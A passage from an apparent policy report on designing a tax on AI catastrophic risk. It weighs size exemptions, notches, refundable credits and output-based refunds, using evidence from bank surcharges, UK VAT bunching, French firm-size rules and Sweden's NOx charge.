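An entrant counts the customers it takes from other firms as a gain, although society gains little from the switch. For example, a developer might spend $4 million to set up and earn $5 million from its customers, $3 million of which its competitors would otherwise have earned. Entering is profitable, but society has spent $4 million to gain $2 million. Free entry can therefore produce too many firms, each paying its own set-up costs, and a higher tax makes entry less attractive.

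Katsoulacos and Xepapadeas find that a licence fee combined with a tax below the harm can do better than a high tax alone. The fee limits the number of firms, while the lower tax allows for their market power. *Optimal Taxation for Polluting Oligopolists with Endogenous Market Structure* (Lee, 1999) shows that the best tax may be below, equal to or above the harm, depending on the curvature of the demand curve, so free entry doesn't always reverse the monopoly result.

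None of this supports a lower rate for small developers. A licence fee would be the same fixed sum for A and B, which would worsen B's handicap. In Schoonbeek and de Vries's (2008) model, the government sets an emission tax, and then an entrant decides whether to challenge a polluting incumbent. In some cases, both the government and the incumbent prefer a tax that keeps the entrant out. Duplicated costs are a real concern in AI, since several labs spend huge sums training similar models, but a government that kept entrants out for this reason would be deliberately entrenching incumbents.

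### Two graduated charges on banks

Banks already face charges that rise with size or importance. Since 2016, a surcharge has required the world's most important banks to fund more of their business with shareholders' money, which can absorb losses, and less with borrowing. The surcharge is a percentage of a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky loans and investments more heavily than safe ones. The bank keeps the money, so the surcharge is not a tax, but shareholders' money generally costs a bank more than debt.

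The Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (2026), in *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布*, gives the latest list, which the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, released in November:

| Group | Surcharge | Banks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 16, including Deutsche Bank and Wells Fargo |
| 2 | 1.5% | 7, including Barclays, Goldman Sachs and UBS |
| 3 | 2% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, ICBC |
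| 4 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 5 | 3.5% | None |

A bank's group depends on a score that combines its size, complexity, cross-border business, links to other institutions and how hard it would be to replace. The surcharge therefore rises with an estimate of the damage the bank's failure would do, of which size is only one part. 第一财经 notes that size has become less important to the scores in recent years. S&P Global (2025) reports that complexity mostly explained the previous year's moves, when Bank of America and ICBC went up a group and Deutsche Bank went down one.

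Each bank's score also reflects its share of the total, because regulators update the denominators every year, according to the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025). If every bank grew by 10 percent, no score would change. A similar score for AI developers would not go out of date as computing power became cheaper, but it would also not reflect a rise in danger across the whole industry.

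A higher surcharge applies to all of a bank's risk-weighted assets, whereas a higher tax bracket applies only to income above a threshold. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets needs another $5 billion of shareholders' money when it moves from group 1 to group 2. The scores have relied heavily on year-end figures, so a bank near the boundary between groups can reduce its derivatives or short-term lending in December and increase them again in January. Economists at the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve have found evidence of this window dressing, which lowers a bank's surcharge without making the bank much safer during the rest of the year.

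A tax on a developer's computation over the whole year would be harder to avoid in this way, but the developer could still move work between years. If A moved 10 units from a busy year to a quiet one in which it was still below the 20-unit step, it would save $6 million under the graduated schedule. Brackets at least avoid the sudden jump that banks face at each step.

A complicated measure of size also gives large companies more to dispute. Walker (2026) reports in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* that six American banks face higher surcharges under US rules than under international rules. The Federal Reserve is preparing to finalise a new formula, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). *Clash of titans* (Volkova 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America oppose a proposed change in how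 the formula treats short-term funding, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley support it. Large AI developers would probably have similar disputes about how to combine computation, users and revenue into one score.

The United Kingdom's bank levy, which began in 2011, is much simpler. It leaves the first £20 billion of every bank's taxable liabilities untaxed and charges only the rest, so a bank's bill doesn't jump when it crosses that threshold. From 2021 the rate was 0.1 percent on short-term funding and half that on long-term funding. At the short-term rate, a bank with £30 billion of taxable liabilities owes £10 million, or 0.03 percent, and one with £500 billion owes £480 million, or 0.096 percent.

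The economists Michael Devereux, Niels Johannesen and John Vella found that the levies Britain and other European countries introduced after the financial crisis led banks to borrow less, as governments had hoped, but also to buy riskier assets. For banks with little capital, the two effects cancelled out, so the levies did not make the weakest banks safer. An AI developer taxed on training computation might likewise train less but take more risks that the tax did not cover, such as testing its models less thoroughly.

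Charges on the largest firms can also come under pressure, as this levy did. The levy originally covered British banks' worldwide business, and in 2015 HSBC considered moving its headquarters out of London. The government announced lower rates that year and later limited the levy to business in the UK.

### Taxing large profits instead

A government that wants the largest AI companies to pay more could raise their tax on profits instead of their tax on risk. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes corporate tax rates that rise with profits. In its example, OpenAI might pay more than 30 percent if it earned $100 billion, while a small family business paid 20 percent.

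The argument is that governments could lose a lot of revenue if AI replaces workers and more income goes to company owners. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, taxes take an average of 34.9 percent of the cost of employing someone, while the average corporate tax rate is 20.2 percent. Windfall Trust also expects profits to collect in a few dominant companies. It considers their unusually large profits a good thing to tax because the companies would mostly carry on the same business despite the tax.

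A graduated profits tax can be combined with a flat tax on risk without changing the price of risk, provided developers can deduct the risk tax from their taxable profits. Suppose A's next unit would earn $1.3 million and do $1 million of harm. A would have $300,000 left after the risk tax, and a 30 percent profits tax would take $90,000 of that, so A would still go ahead. A unit that did the same harm but earned only $600,000 would lose money after the risk tax, whatever the rate on profits. Without the deduction, A would owe $390,000 in profits tax on the first unit and lose $90,000 on a project that benefits society.

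Windfall Trust acknowledges that companies would try to split up or to move their profits abroad. It therefore wants to build on an international agreement that sets a 15 percent minimum tax for multinationals with annual revenue of at least €750 million. The agreement is going ahead, but it does not currently apply to American multinationals, so it would miss most of the largest AI developers.

A profits tax would also do little to help B in its first years, because B would still have to pay $9 million for the risk tax and compliance. B's investors accept a high chance of losing everything in return for a small chance of an enormous profit. A higher rate on that profit, with no refund for failed investments, could make them less willing to fund a challenge to A.

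## Exempting small developers: where the line falls and how firms respond

A government could also leave small developers out of the tax. An exemption frees a developer below a set size from both the tax and the work of complying with it. An allowance leaves every developer's first few units untaxed. Entrant B, which now has 5 units, would owe no tax under either, but the two treat it very differently once it grows.

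Suppose the line is at 10 units. As before, each unit does $1 million of harm, the tax is $1 million a unit and compliance costs $4 million a year. Under an allowance, every developer still has to file, because the tax office needs to know how far above 10 units it is. The cost of tax and compliance together would be:

| Units | No relief | Exemption | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $9 million | $0 | $4 million |
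| 10 | $14 million | $0 | $4 million |
| Just over 10 | $14 million | $14 million | $4 million |
| 20 | $24 million | $24 million | $14 million |
| 100 | $104 million | $104 million | $94 million |

Economists call the $14 million jump in the exemption column a notch. The allowance instead creates a kink, where the tax bill rises smoothly and only the marginal rate changes, here from zero to $1 million. Both can cause bunching, in which firms cluster just below the threshold, but a notch gives them a much stronger reason to do it.

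If B earns $1.5 million from each unit, it makes $15 million at 10 units under the exemption. At 20 units it would earn $30 million and pay $24 million in tax, leaving $6 million. It would have to reach 38 units, where it earns $57 million and pays $42 million, to make $15 million again. Under the allowance, each unit above 10 adds $500,000 to its profit, so it has no reason to stop at 10.

The exemption therefore makes it easy for B to enter the market but hard for it to grow. If B stays at 10 units, it may never threaten A, so an exemption meant to prevent entrenchment could help entrench A.

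### Where the line should go

B's five units would earn $7.5 million and do $5 million of harm, so society gains $2.5 million if B enters and spends nothing on compliance. With no relief, B stays out. But the exemption also lets B expand to 10 units for free. If the next five units would earn only $100,000 each, B would still add them, and society would lose $900,000 on each. That would turn the $2.5 million gain into a $2 million loss.

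Lowering the line to 5 units would prevent this but would also discourage B from growing when its next units were worth having. The best line must balance saved compliance costs against unpriced harm and firms choosing the wrong size.

Dharmapala, Slemrod and Wilson (2011), in *Tax policy and the missing middle*, model a government that needs to raise revenue and spends the same fixed amount collecting tax from each firm, however little the firm pays. Firms differ in productivity, but the government can see only their output, so it has to base the exemption on output. The best threshold is where exempting one more firm saves as much in collection costs as it adds to the industry's production costs. Production costs rise because some firms cut their output to the threshold and others have to make up the difference.

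This leaves a range of sizes above the line that no firm chooses, which is the missing middle of the title. For B it runs from 10 to 38 units. In the model, a missing middle can be worth accepting when the tax raises little more than it costs to collect. But an exemption so low that only a few firms use it makes society worse off. Firms have fixed costs, so none would naturally be that small, and those that shrink to qualify lose about as much profit as they save in tax.

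Dharmapala and colleagues also work out how to tax firms just above the line if the rate doesn't have to be flat. The smallest taxed firm should pay the cost of collecting from it, plus the industry's average net tax on only the units above the line, so the best exemption for that firm is much like an allowance.

Nothing in this model is harmful, so the only thing lost when a small firm escapes the tax is revenue. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, adds external harm. His firms can comply with a rule that makes each unit less harmful, or they can stay below a size line and ignore it. Raising the line has two effects:

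1. Firms already clustered at the old line expand to the new one. Each extra unit benefits society only if it earns more than the full harm it does.
2. Some larger firms shrink to the line, so they produce fewer units but do more harm with each one.

The second effect can raise or lower total harm. Suppose a firm avoids the rule by shrinking from 30 units to 10, and each unregulated unit does $1 million of harm. Total harm falls from $15 million to $10 million if the rule had halved the harm per unit, but rises from $6 million to $10 million if the rule had cut it by 80 percent.

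Compliance costs mostly cancel out in this calculation. A firm that is only just willing to shrink saves the cost of complying but gives up the same amount in profit, so society gains nothing from the saving. Kaplow concludes that the best exemption can be zero however expensive compliance is, provided that unregulated output is harmful enough, as it might well be with catastrophic risk. This is surprising because high compliance costs are the usual argument for exempting small firms.

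Shrinking is always bad for society if the firm was paying for its full harm before. B makes the same $15 million profit at 38 units as at 10. If it shrinks to 10, harm falls by $28 million but tax revenue falls by $38 million, so society is $10 million worse off. Kaplow finds that when some firms shrink to the line and others stay above it, the best tax on the larger firms is lower than the harm they do, because a lower tax tempts fewer of them to shrink. Exempting B would therefore give the government a reason to undercharge A.

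Sometimes, though, the government wants firms to shrink. Kaplow shows that a rule can be worthwhile even if every firm stays below the line and never has to comply, because unregulated firms would otherwise produce too much. If models became much more dangerous above a certain scale, a notch just below that scale could work as a soft cap on training runs.

### How firms have responded to other lines

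No one has yet seen how AI developers behave near a tax threshold, but economists have studied many other firms near similar thresholds. One of the clearest cases is France, where a firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, report its labour contracts to the government monthly, and follow stricter rules on collective dismissals.

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax records for French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate the cost of these rules. The number of firms normally falls in a regular pattern as size increases. France had too many firms just below 50 employees, too few from 50 to about 58, and fewer large firms than the pattern among smaller ones would predict. From these deviations, the researchers calculated that the rules cost firms about as much as a 2.3 percent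 tax on labour.

The bunching was strong even though the notch was small. By their estimate, the fiftieth employee added a one-off cost of about a fifth of an average worker's pay. The firms just below the line were also unusually productive for their size, which suggests that the rules held back some of the most promising firms.

Most of the estimated damage, 3.4 percent of GDP, came from unemployment, because French wages did not fall enough to offset the extra cost of labour. If wages had been fully flexible, the loss would have been 1.3 percent of GDP, nearly all of it the cost of complying with the rules. Only 0.02 percent of GDP was lost because workers were in the wrong firms. Visible bunching at an AI threshold would therefore not by itself prove that the threshold was doing serious economic damage. However, the calculation leaves out any future competition that France lost when promising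 firms stayed small.

The threshold for value-added tax (VAT) in the United Kingdom more closely resembles an exemption from a tax on AI. A registered business charges VAT on its sales and can reclaim the VAT it pays on its purchases. A business below a set annual turnover doesn't have to register. Liu, Lockwood and colleagues, in *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching*, studied 968,353 companies between 2004 and 2015. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of companies at each level of turnover, leaving out those near the threshold, and compared the curve with the actual numbers.

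The excess of companies just below the line was about 1.4 times the number that would normally be in a £1,000 band of turnover. This bunching was clear but modest, partly because 43 percent of companies below the line had registered anyway. Registering benefits companies that buy a lot of taxed inputs or sell mainly to other businesses, which can reclaim the VAT they are charged. Bunching was strongest among companies in competitive markets and those selling mostly to the public, which would find it hard to pass the tax on.

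Liu and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that some of the bunching came from companies under-reporting their sales to stay below the threshold. An AI developer might be tempted to under-report its computation in the same way, which would leave some risk untaxed and give the government a false record of where the risk was.

American hog farming is the best-documented example for environmental harm. In 2003 the US government tightened its water pollution rules for large livestock farms, including those with at least 2,500 hogs. Sneeringer and Key (2011), in *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations*, tested for a sudden break in the number of farms at that threshold. They found none before the new rules. By 2007, about 8 percent of the farms near the threshold that the rules might have covered were staying just below it to avoid regulation, and as many as 23 percent were in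 some states.

A farm could stay below the line by shrinking, growing more slowly or starting out smaller. The last is probably the cheapest, since it is easier to build a small barn than to leave part of a large one empty. The Pig Site's *Strict Rules Limit Farm Size* (2012) points out that farms avoiding the rules gave up the lower cost per animal that comes with a larger herd. A government watching only for AI companies that cut back would miss start-ups that planned around the threshold from the beginning.

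The rules still reduced some water pollution. *Size-based regulation and water quality* (2025) linked records of Iowa hog farms to data from water monitors and found that ammonia concentrations fell by 6 to 8 percentage points downstream of large farms. *Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity* also finds clustering near the threshold in California's carbon market, which exempts firms with low emissions, but estimates that removing the exemption would raise productivity by only 0.2 percent.

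All this evidence comes from industries where most firms grow slowly. A successful AI developer may use several times as much computation each year as the year before. If B went from 10 units to 40 in a single year, it would skip the missing middle, and the notch would hardly affect it. Investors betting on B becoming the next A would probably want it to grow that fast. Bunching seems more likely among developers with modest ambitions, such as a company that makes a specialised model for hospitals and has no plans to compete at the frontier.

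### Why computation lines age

Unlike a threshold for the number of hogs on a farm, a threshold for training computation becomes outdated within a few years, because better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Suppose the amount needed falls by two-thirds every year. A model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> after one year, 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> after two, and 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> after three. If the threshold stayed at 10<sup>25</sup>, an equally dangerous model would be exempt within three years.

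One answer is to lower the line every year, as the U.S. Senate text of the Sanders bill requires. But it is hard to know how far to lower it, because the best training methods are trade secrets. The Treasury would have to rely on the developers' own information or on estimates from published research. An annual adjustment would also be out of date for part of each year if progress suddenly sped up.

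Even a line adjusted perfectly for better training methods would soon stop exempting small developers. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second needs about 6.9 million hours to do 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which costs about $14 million at $2 an hour. If the adjustment lowers the line by two-thirds every year, and the price of computation halves every two years, a training run at the line would cost about $43,000 after four years. A university student with a small grant could then owe the tax and face $4 million in compliance costs.

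The exemption threshold has to fall over time to keep taxing models of the same capability, but it has to rise as computation becomes cheaper if it is to keep exempting companies of the same size. Two separate tests would make more sense, one for whether a model is dangerous enough to tax and another for whether its developer is small enough to deserve help with the cost.

The first test might not need to track a fixed capability forever. A model that could break into most computer systems today might be less dangerous in four years if those systems become more secure. But some dangers would not diminish this way, and a government that kept the line fixed would be assuming that society's defences improve as fast as training methods.

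### Getting under the line

Developers could also get under a computation line without waiting for better training methods, by using distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a large one. A small model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations on text from a model 100 times its size would be well below a line of 10<sup>25</sup>, even if it had learned much of what made the large one dangerous.

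Counting the computation that produced the text would help. As a rule of thumb, generating a token takes a third as much computation as training the same model on it. Since the large model is 100 times the size, generating the text would take about 33 times as much computation as training the small model on it. The total would be about 3.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is above the line. The EU's AI Act counts the generation of synthetic data as part of training. This approach works less well if a developer needs only a few well-chosen answers, because producing them would add very little to the total.

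Developers can also stay below the line by using less computation to train a model and more to run it. Ansari describes how a model that reasons for longer can match one that took far more computation to train. French firms did something similar when hiring a fiftieth employee became expensive. The rules counted employees rather than hours, so firms just below the line had their employees work longer. Garicano and colleagues found that average annual hours per worker rose there from about 1,650 to 1,710.

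A tax could also count the computation used to run models, but then a popular service that answers simple questions for millions of people might exceed the exemption threshold with a harmless model. Direct tests of what a model can do would probably identify dangerous models better than any measure of computation. Such tests are expensive, though, so they could replace one compliance cost with another.

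A revenue threshold, like the Sanders bill's $200 million, has a different weakness. It exempts well-funded laboratories with few customers, even though they can easily afford $4 million for compliance. Such a laboratory could also stay exempt by delaying sales or giving its product away until it was ready to pay.

A better test would exempt a developer only if it were small by several measures. It might require revenue below $200 million and annual spending on computation below $100 million, the figure New York first used to define a large developer. At the prices above, a training run of 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost about $280 million, so a developer that completed one in a single year would owe the tax regardless of its revenue.

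If the exemption depended on last year's size, a new company could do an enormous training run in its first year and owe nothing. British VAT rules deal with this problem by requiring a business to register if its turnover was above the threshold over the past twelve months or is likely to go over it in the next thirty days. A similar rule for AI could work well, because developers reserve chips for large runs well in advance.

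### Counting related companies

An exemption also gives large companies a strong reason to split up. Under the graduated rate in the previous section, company A could save $32 million by splitting into five. With an exemption at 10 units, it could split into ten companies of 10 units each and avoid its entire $104 million bill. In India, many labour rules apply only to firms with at least ten workers, and Dharmapala and colleagues mention a report of factories there with several office doors, each with a different company name on it.

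In France, splitting a company adds administrative work, because each part must file separate accounts and show that it operates independently. Garicano and colleagues found the usual break in the distribution of company sizes at 50 employees even among companies that belonged to no larger group, so splitting can't explain most of the bunching just below that size. But when they counted each group's subsidiaries as one company, the break was smaller, which suggests that some groups had split to avoid the rules.

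An aggregation rule prevents the simplest version of this trick. The Sanders bill uses a test from the tax code, which generally treats companies as one employer if they share more than 50 percent of their ownership. A could avoid such a rule by owning 49 percent of each of ten laboratories, renting them its chips and licensing their models back. To catch this arrangement, the rule would have to cover contracts and financing as well as shares, as the Wyden white paper does for data centres.

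A broad rule could hurt the companies the exemption is supposed to help. Suppose an investment fund owns 60 percent of B and 60 percent of a much larger AI company. The two have never shared staff, chips or models, but an ownership test would count them as one company, and B would lose its exemption. Start-ups might then avoid investors who hold stakes in other AI companies, even though those investors often have the most money and expertise.

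A tax on risk would more sensibly group companies that share the things that make a model dangerous. If company B trains on company A's chips, starts from A's unreleased models or gives A control over what it builds, their computation should be counted together, but probably not if they only have a shareholder in common. The tax office would find this test harder to apply than an ownership percentage, so it might start with ownership and let companies show that they operate separately.

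### Moving or softening the line

Indexing is the standard remedy for a threshold that goes out of date, and it is easy enough when the threshold is an amount of money. If prices rose by 3 percent a year, a fixed $200 million threshold would be worth about $149 million in today's money after ten years, and the tax would gradually reach smaller companies. The Sanders bill adjusts its computation threshold but not its $200 million threshold. During the years that Liu and colleagues studied, the UK raised its VAT threshold annually to keep up with inflation, from £58,000 to £81,000.

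British companies kept bunching below the new line each year, because indexing moves a notch without making it smaller. Inflation may also be the wrong index for AI, because the leading companies' revenue and computation can grow much faster than prices. The government could instead set the line at, say, 10 percent of the average for the three largest developers. That would exempt companies that are small compared with their rivals, however large they become in absolute terms. But it would also let the untaxed risk grow with the industry, as with the bank scores in the previous section.

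The government could shrink the notch by withdrawing the exemption gradually, but the tax on additional risk would then be too high throughout the phase-out range. Suppose a developer owed nothing at 10 units and the full $30 million at 30 units, with its bill rising evenly in between. Each unit in that range would add $1.5 million to its bill, more than the $1 million of harm the unit causes. The developer would turn down a unit worth $1.3 million to it, although society would gain $300,000 from that unit.

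An allowance avoids both problems, but it gives A a $10 million tax cut that A doesn't need and leaves the $4 million compliance cost in place for everyone. If the government excused developers below 10 units from filing, it would create a new $4 million notch at the line, which is still much better than the exemption's $14 million notch. B would need to reach only 18 units, rather than 38, to be as well off as it was at 10.

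None of these changes taxes output below the threshold. Kaplow's model suggests that the government could do so without the usual compliance costs, because enforcing an exemption based on output already requires it to know roughly how much exempt firms produce. He finds that the best arrangement taxes unregulated output for the full harm it does and regulated output for the smaller harm it does, and lets each firm choose whether to be regulated.

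For AI, this could mean a short tax return for small developers. A cloud provider would report how much computation B had bought, much as an employer reports wages, and B would pay a standard rate without an audit. If filing the return cost B $500,000, B's total bill for five units would be $5.5 million. B would still enter, since the units earn $7.5 million, but it would turn down the extra units worth $100,000 each. Society would gain $2 million, instead of losing $2 million as it did under the exemption.

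The standard rate would be wrong for some developers, because a cloud bill doesn't show what a model can do or how carefully its developer tested it. A developer that believed its work was safer than average could choose the full audit and pay a lower rate. B would still face a $5.5 million bill that many start-ups would struggle to pay.

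## Credits and refunds that keep the price on risk

A government that taxes small developers in full can still give them some money back. If the payment doesn't depend on how much risk a developer creates, the developer still owes the full tax on each additional unit of risk. The simplest such payment is a flat credit, a fixed sum that every developer subtracts from its tax bill.

With a tax rate *t*, a compliance cost *F*, a credit *K* and *q* units, the average burden is *t* + (*F* − *K*)/*q*. If the credit equals the compliance cost, the second term disappears and developers of every size have the same average burden. A $4 million credit does this for incumbent A, with 100 units, and entrant B, with 5:

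| | Incumbent A | Entrant B |
|---|---|---|
| Tax and compliance | $104 million | $9 million |
| Flat credit | $4 million | $4 million |
| Total after the credit | $100 million | $5 million |
| Average burden per unit | $1 million | $1 million |
| Tax on the next unit | $1 million | $1 million |

B now enters because its five units earn $7.5 million and cost it $5 million. It turns down a sixth unit that would earn only $100,000, which it would have accepted under an exemption. It can also grow without facing a notch.

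The credit moves the compliance cost to the public without reducing it. Society still loses $1.5 million when B enters, as it did under the graduated rate, unless the extra competition is worth that much. With the short tax return based on cloud bills, a credit of $500,000 would be enough, so it makes sense to simplify the paperwork first and then cover the remaining compliance cost.

B's capital also remains more expensive than A's. Letting B delay the tax until it had revenue would address this more directly than a larger credit, although the government would lose the tax if B went bankrupt first.

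### Shell companies

The credit has to be refundable, meaning that the government pays out whatever is left once the tax bill reaches zero. Otherwise the credit would become an allowance of four units, and a developer with three units could add a fourth without owing any tax.

But a refundable credit rewards anyone who can claim it cheaply. Someone could register a company, do a tiny training run, spend $50,000 on paperwork and collect nearly $4 million. A could split into ten companies and claim $40 million. It would gain nothing by splitting if each company had to spend $4 million on compliance, but it would save $30 million if they shared auditors and spent only $1 million each.

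An aggregation rule would limit A to one credit, but it wouldn't stop unconnected people from setting up shell companies. A minimum size would stop most of them, but if the credit started at two units, a developer with one unit would have a $4 million incentive to create more risk.

It seems better to reimburse what developers spend on compliance, up to $4 million. A shell company that spent $50,000 would then get only $50,000. Developers would have little reason to bargain with their auditors if the government paid the whole bill, so it might pay 90 percent and leave B to pay $400,000.

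### Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides

A government can also return the revenue in proportion to how much each firm produces. Sweden has done this since 1992 with a charge on nitrogen oxides, gases from burning fuel that acidify lakes and harm people's lungs. *Innovation effects of the Swedish NOx charge* (Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner, 2010) describes how the charge came about.

The charge first covered about 200 combustion plants, mostly boilers, that each produced at least 50 gigawatt-hours of useful energy a year. Continuous monitoring cost 140,000 to 193,000 kronor per plant per year, too much for small plants. Charging only large plants would have put them at a disadvantage, so Sweden used the refund to protect them from small ones, the reverse of the problem in AI. As monitoring became cheaper and the charge proved effective, the government lowered the threshold to 40 gigawatt-hours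 in 1996 and 25 in 1997, which raised the number of plants covered to about 400.

Naturvårdsverket's *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025), a report by the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency, gives the calculation for 2024:

1. Each plant owes 50 kronor per kilogram of nitrogen oxides. Together the plants emitted 11,453 tonnes, so they owed about 573 million kronor.
2. The agency deducts about 11 million kronor for its own costs, reserves 20 million for corrections and adds about 20 million left over from the year before. That leaves about 561 million to return.
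3. It divides this by the 65.2 million megawatt-hours of useful energy that the plants produced, which gives a refund of 8.61 kronor per megawatt-hour.
4. Each plant receives 8.61 kronor for every megawatt-hour it produced, minus 50 kronor for every kilogram it emitted. If the result is negative, the plant pays the difference.

A plant that produced 100,000 megawatt-hours got 861,000 kronor back. If it emitted 10,000 kilograms, it owed 500,000 kronor and gained 361,000 overall. If it emitted 30,000 kilograms, it lost 639,000 overall. In both cases, emitting one kilogram less would have saved it nearly 50 kronor. Of the 415 boilers and other units that owed the charge, 113 got back more than they owed.

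The refund also shrinks the jump in cost at the threshold. Regelrådet's *Yttrande över Naturvårdsverkets rapport Förslag till förändrad NOx-avgift*, an opinion from the council that reviews Swedish business regulation, reports a concern that firms will build smaller boilers, because one that reaches 25 gigawatt-hours owes the charge on all its emissions. At the average emission rate for 2024, such a boiler owes 220,000 kronor but gets back about 215,000, so most of the remaining cost is monitoring, though the jump is larger for boilers with higher emission rates.

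*The Environmental Charge on Emissions of Nitrogen Oxides in Energy Production Act* (1990) gives plants a strong reason to measure their emissions properly. A plant without approved meters pays as if it emitted 0.25 grams per megajoule of fuel (0.9 kilograms per megawatt-hour), while the average plant emits 0.176 kilograms per megawatt-hour of useful energy. A tax on AI could likewise assume a high level of risk for any developer that doesn't keep adequate records.

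### What happened to Swedish emissions

Emissions per unit of energy fell by 40 percent in the first three years and had halved by 2007. Naturvårdsverket puts the total fall since 1992 at about 57 percent, although progress has stalled since the 2010s. Each plant already had its own emission limit, but most went well below it once the charge took effect. According to Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner, about a third of the early reductions cost little or nothing. Operators were already adjusting combustion to save fuel, and the new meters let them take nitrogen oxides into account as well.

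France introduced a charge on nitrogen oxides in 1990, at about 1 percent of the Swedish rate, and spent the revenue on subsidies for cleaner equipment and research. The charge had no measurable effect on emissions. France kept the rate low because of worries about competitiveness, which Sweden's refund had largely settled. France also didn't require continuous monitoring, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the difference came from Sweden's higher rate.

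Sweden succeeded in making energy cleaner, not in producing less of it. Total emissions from the plants stayed at around 15,000 tonnes a year up to 2007, while their energy output rose by 77 percent, partly because more plants had joined. *Rebating Environmental Policy Revenues* explains that such refunds work as a subsidy to output, so firms cut their emission rates more and their production less than would be best. In 2024 the average Swedish plant paid 8.80 kronor in charges for an extra megawatt-hour and got 8.61 back, so the charge gave it almost no reason to produce less.

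Naturvårdsverket has since proposed returning only 60 percent of the revenue from the NOx charge. Its *Förslag till förändrad NOx-avgift* argues that the full refund weakens the incentive to cut emissions and subsidises burning fuel. Plants still got nearly all the revenue back in 2024.

A refund like Sweden's looks promising for AI if better testing and security can make the same service much safer at a modest cost. But if the main way to reduce catastrophic risk is to build fewer very powerful models, a refund would remove most of the tax's effect.

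The Swedish refund also moved money from smaller plants to larger ones. In 2007, plants that produced less than 50 gigawatt-hours emitted an average of 0.330 kilograms per megawatt-hour, while larger plants averaged 0.194. The charge was 40 kronor per kilogram and the refund was 8.02 kronor per megawatt-hour, so the average small plant lost 5.18 kronor per megawatt-hour and the average large one gained 0.26. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner think economies of scale probably explain the difference, since the best cleaning equipment is expensive and a plant can't buy half of it. Safety work on AI may well have similar economies of scale, in which case the refund would move money from B to A.

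Even if A and B were equally safe, a refund in proportion to output would not narrow the compliance gap. Each would get its whole tax back but still spend $4 million on compliance, so the gap would remain $760,000 a unit.

### Refunds in a concentrated market

Refunds can help when a few firms dominate a market, because they subsidize output and so can offset those firms' tendency to sell too little. Gersbach and Requate (2004), in *Emission taxes and optimal refunding schemes*, find that refunds are harmful under perfect competition. But with a few identical firms, a tax whose revenue funds the refunds can achieve the best outcome, provided the harm from pollution is greater than the distortion from market power.

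The monopolist in the section on graduated rates did $3 of harm per unit and needed a $2 subsidy per unit to produce the right amount. A $3 tax could pay for that subsidy and leave $1 over. If the harm were only $1, a tax equal to the harm would not cover the subsidy.

The trouble is that a large firm gets back much of its own tax. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner write the total cost of firm *j* as

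*C<sub>j</sub>* = *c<sub>j</sub>* + *t* × *e<sub>j</sub>* − *s<sub>j</sub>* × *t* × *E*,

where *c<sub>j</sub>* is its production cost, including any spending on cleaner methods, *e<sub>j</sub>* its emissions, *s<sub>j</sub>* its share of output and *E* everyone's emissions together. If the firm emits one unit less, its tax falls by *t*. But the total to be refunded also falls by *t*, and the firm loses its share of that. It therefore saves only *t* × (1 − *s<sub>j</sub>*).

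Suppose A and B are the only developers and share the refund in proportion to their 100 and 5 units of activity. The saving from making the same output safer, by enough to remove one unit of risk, would be:

| | Incumbent A | Entrant B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the refund | 95.2% | 4.8% |
| Saving with a full refund | $48,000 | $952,000 |
| Saving with a 60% refund | $429,000 | $971,000 |
| Saving with a refund rate fixed in advance | $1 million | $1 million |

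With a full refund, B has 20 times as much reason as A to prevent the same $1 million of harm, and A would not spend $50,000 to prevent it.

Sweden mostly avoided this problem by putting several industries into one system. In *Market Power and Output-Based Refunding of Environmental Policy Revenues*, Fischer (2003) puts the largest producer's share at about 2 percent, while Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner say a single owner once reached 12 percent. That owner would still have saved 44 of the 50 kronor. In *Diffusion of NOx abatement technologies in Sweden*, however, Bonilla, Coria and colleagues find some indication that market power in the heat and power sector weakened firms' incentive to invest in one group of cleaning technologies.

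Fischer analyzes a refund shared by only two firms. If they are identical, each saves only half the tax by cutting a unit of emissions, so the government has to double the rate to restore the incentive. If they differ in size, no single rate can give both the right incentive. When both can cut emissions at the same cost, the larger firm takes less care and makes net payments to the smaller one. In AI, these payments would help B, but only because A had become more dangerous. The model assumes a fixed number of firms, so it can't show whether the payments would attract entrants.

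Fischer prefers to fix the refund per unit of output in advance, at a level that should return all the revenue, so that a firm can't raise its refund by polluting more. The published version, *Market power and output-based refunding of environmental policy revenues* (Fischer 2011), finds that the ordinary refund leads to higher output, emissions and overall costs than a fixed refund that aims for the same emissions per unit. The government would have to avoid resetting the refund each year to match the previous year's revenue, because A would learn that creating more risk one year brought a bigger refund the next.

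A refund can also discourage firms from sharing what they know. Suppose a developer with 20 percent of the market finds a cheap way to make models safer, and publishing it would cut its rivals' tax bills by $100 million. The developer's own refund would then fall by $20 million, which would not happen under a tax without refunds. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner suggest that this disincentive may have mattered in Sweden, where many of the cheapest improvements were small adjustments that nobody could patent. It would be a serious drawback in AI, where a disaster at one company could harm everyone.

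### What an AI refund could reward

Swedish plants produce useful energy, which the agency can add up across plants as different as a paper mill and a waste incinerator. AI developers have no such common output, and they would try to produce more of whatever the government chose to measure.

Revenue is the easiest basis for refunds to check, but using it would favour companies that already have customers. If A earned $10 billion and B $50 million, A would get $104.5 million of the $105 million collected in tax. Before compliance costs, A would gain $4.5 million from the tax and B would lose the same amount. A developer that gave its model away would get no refund.

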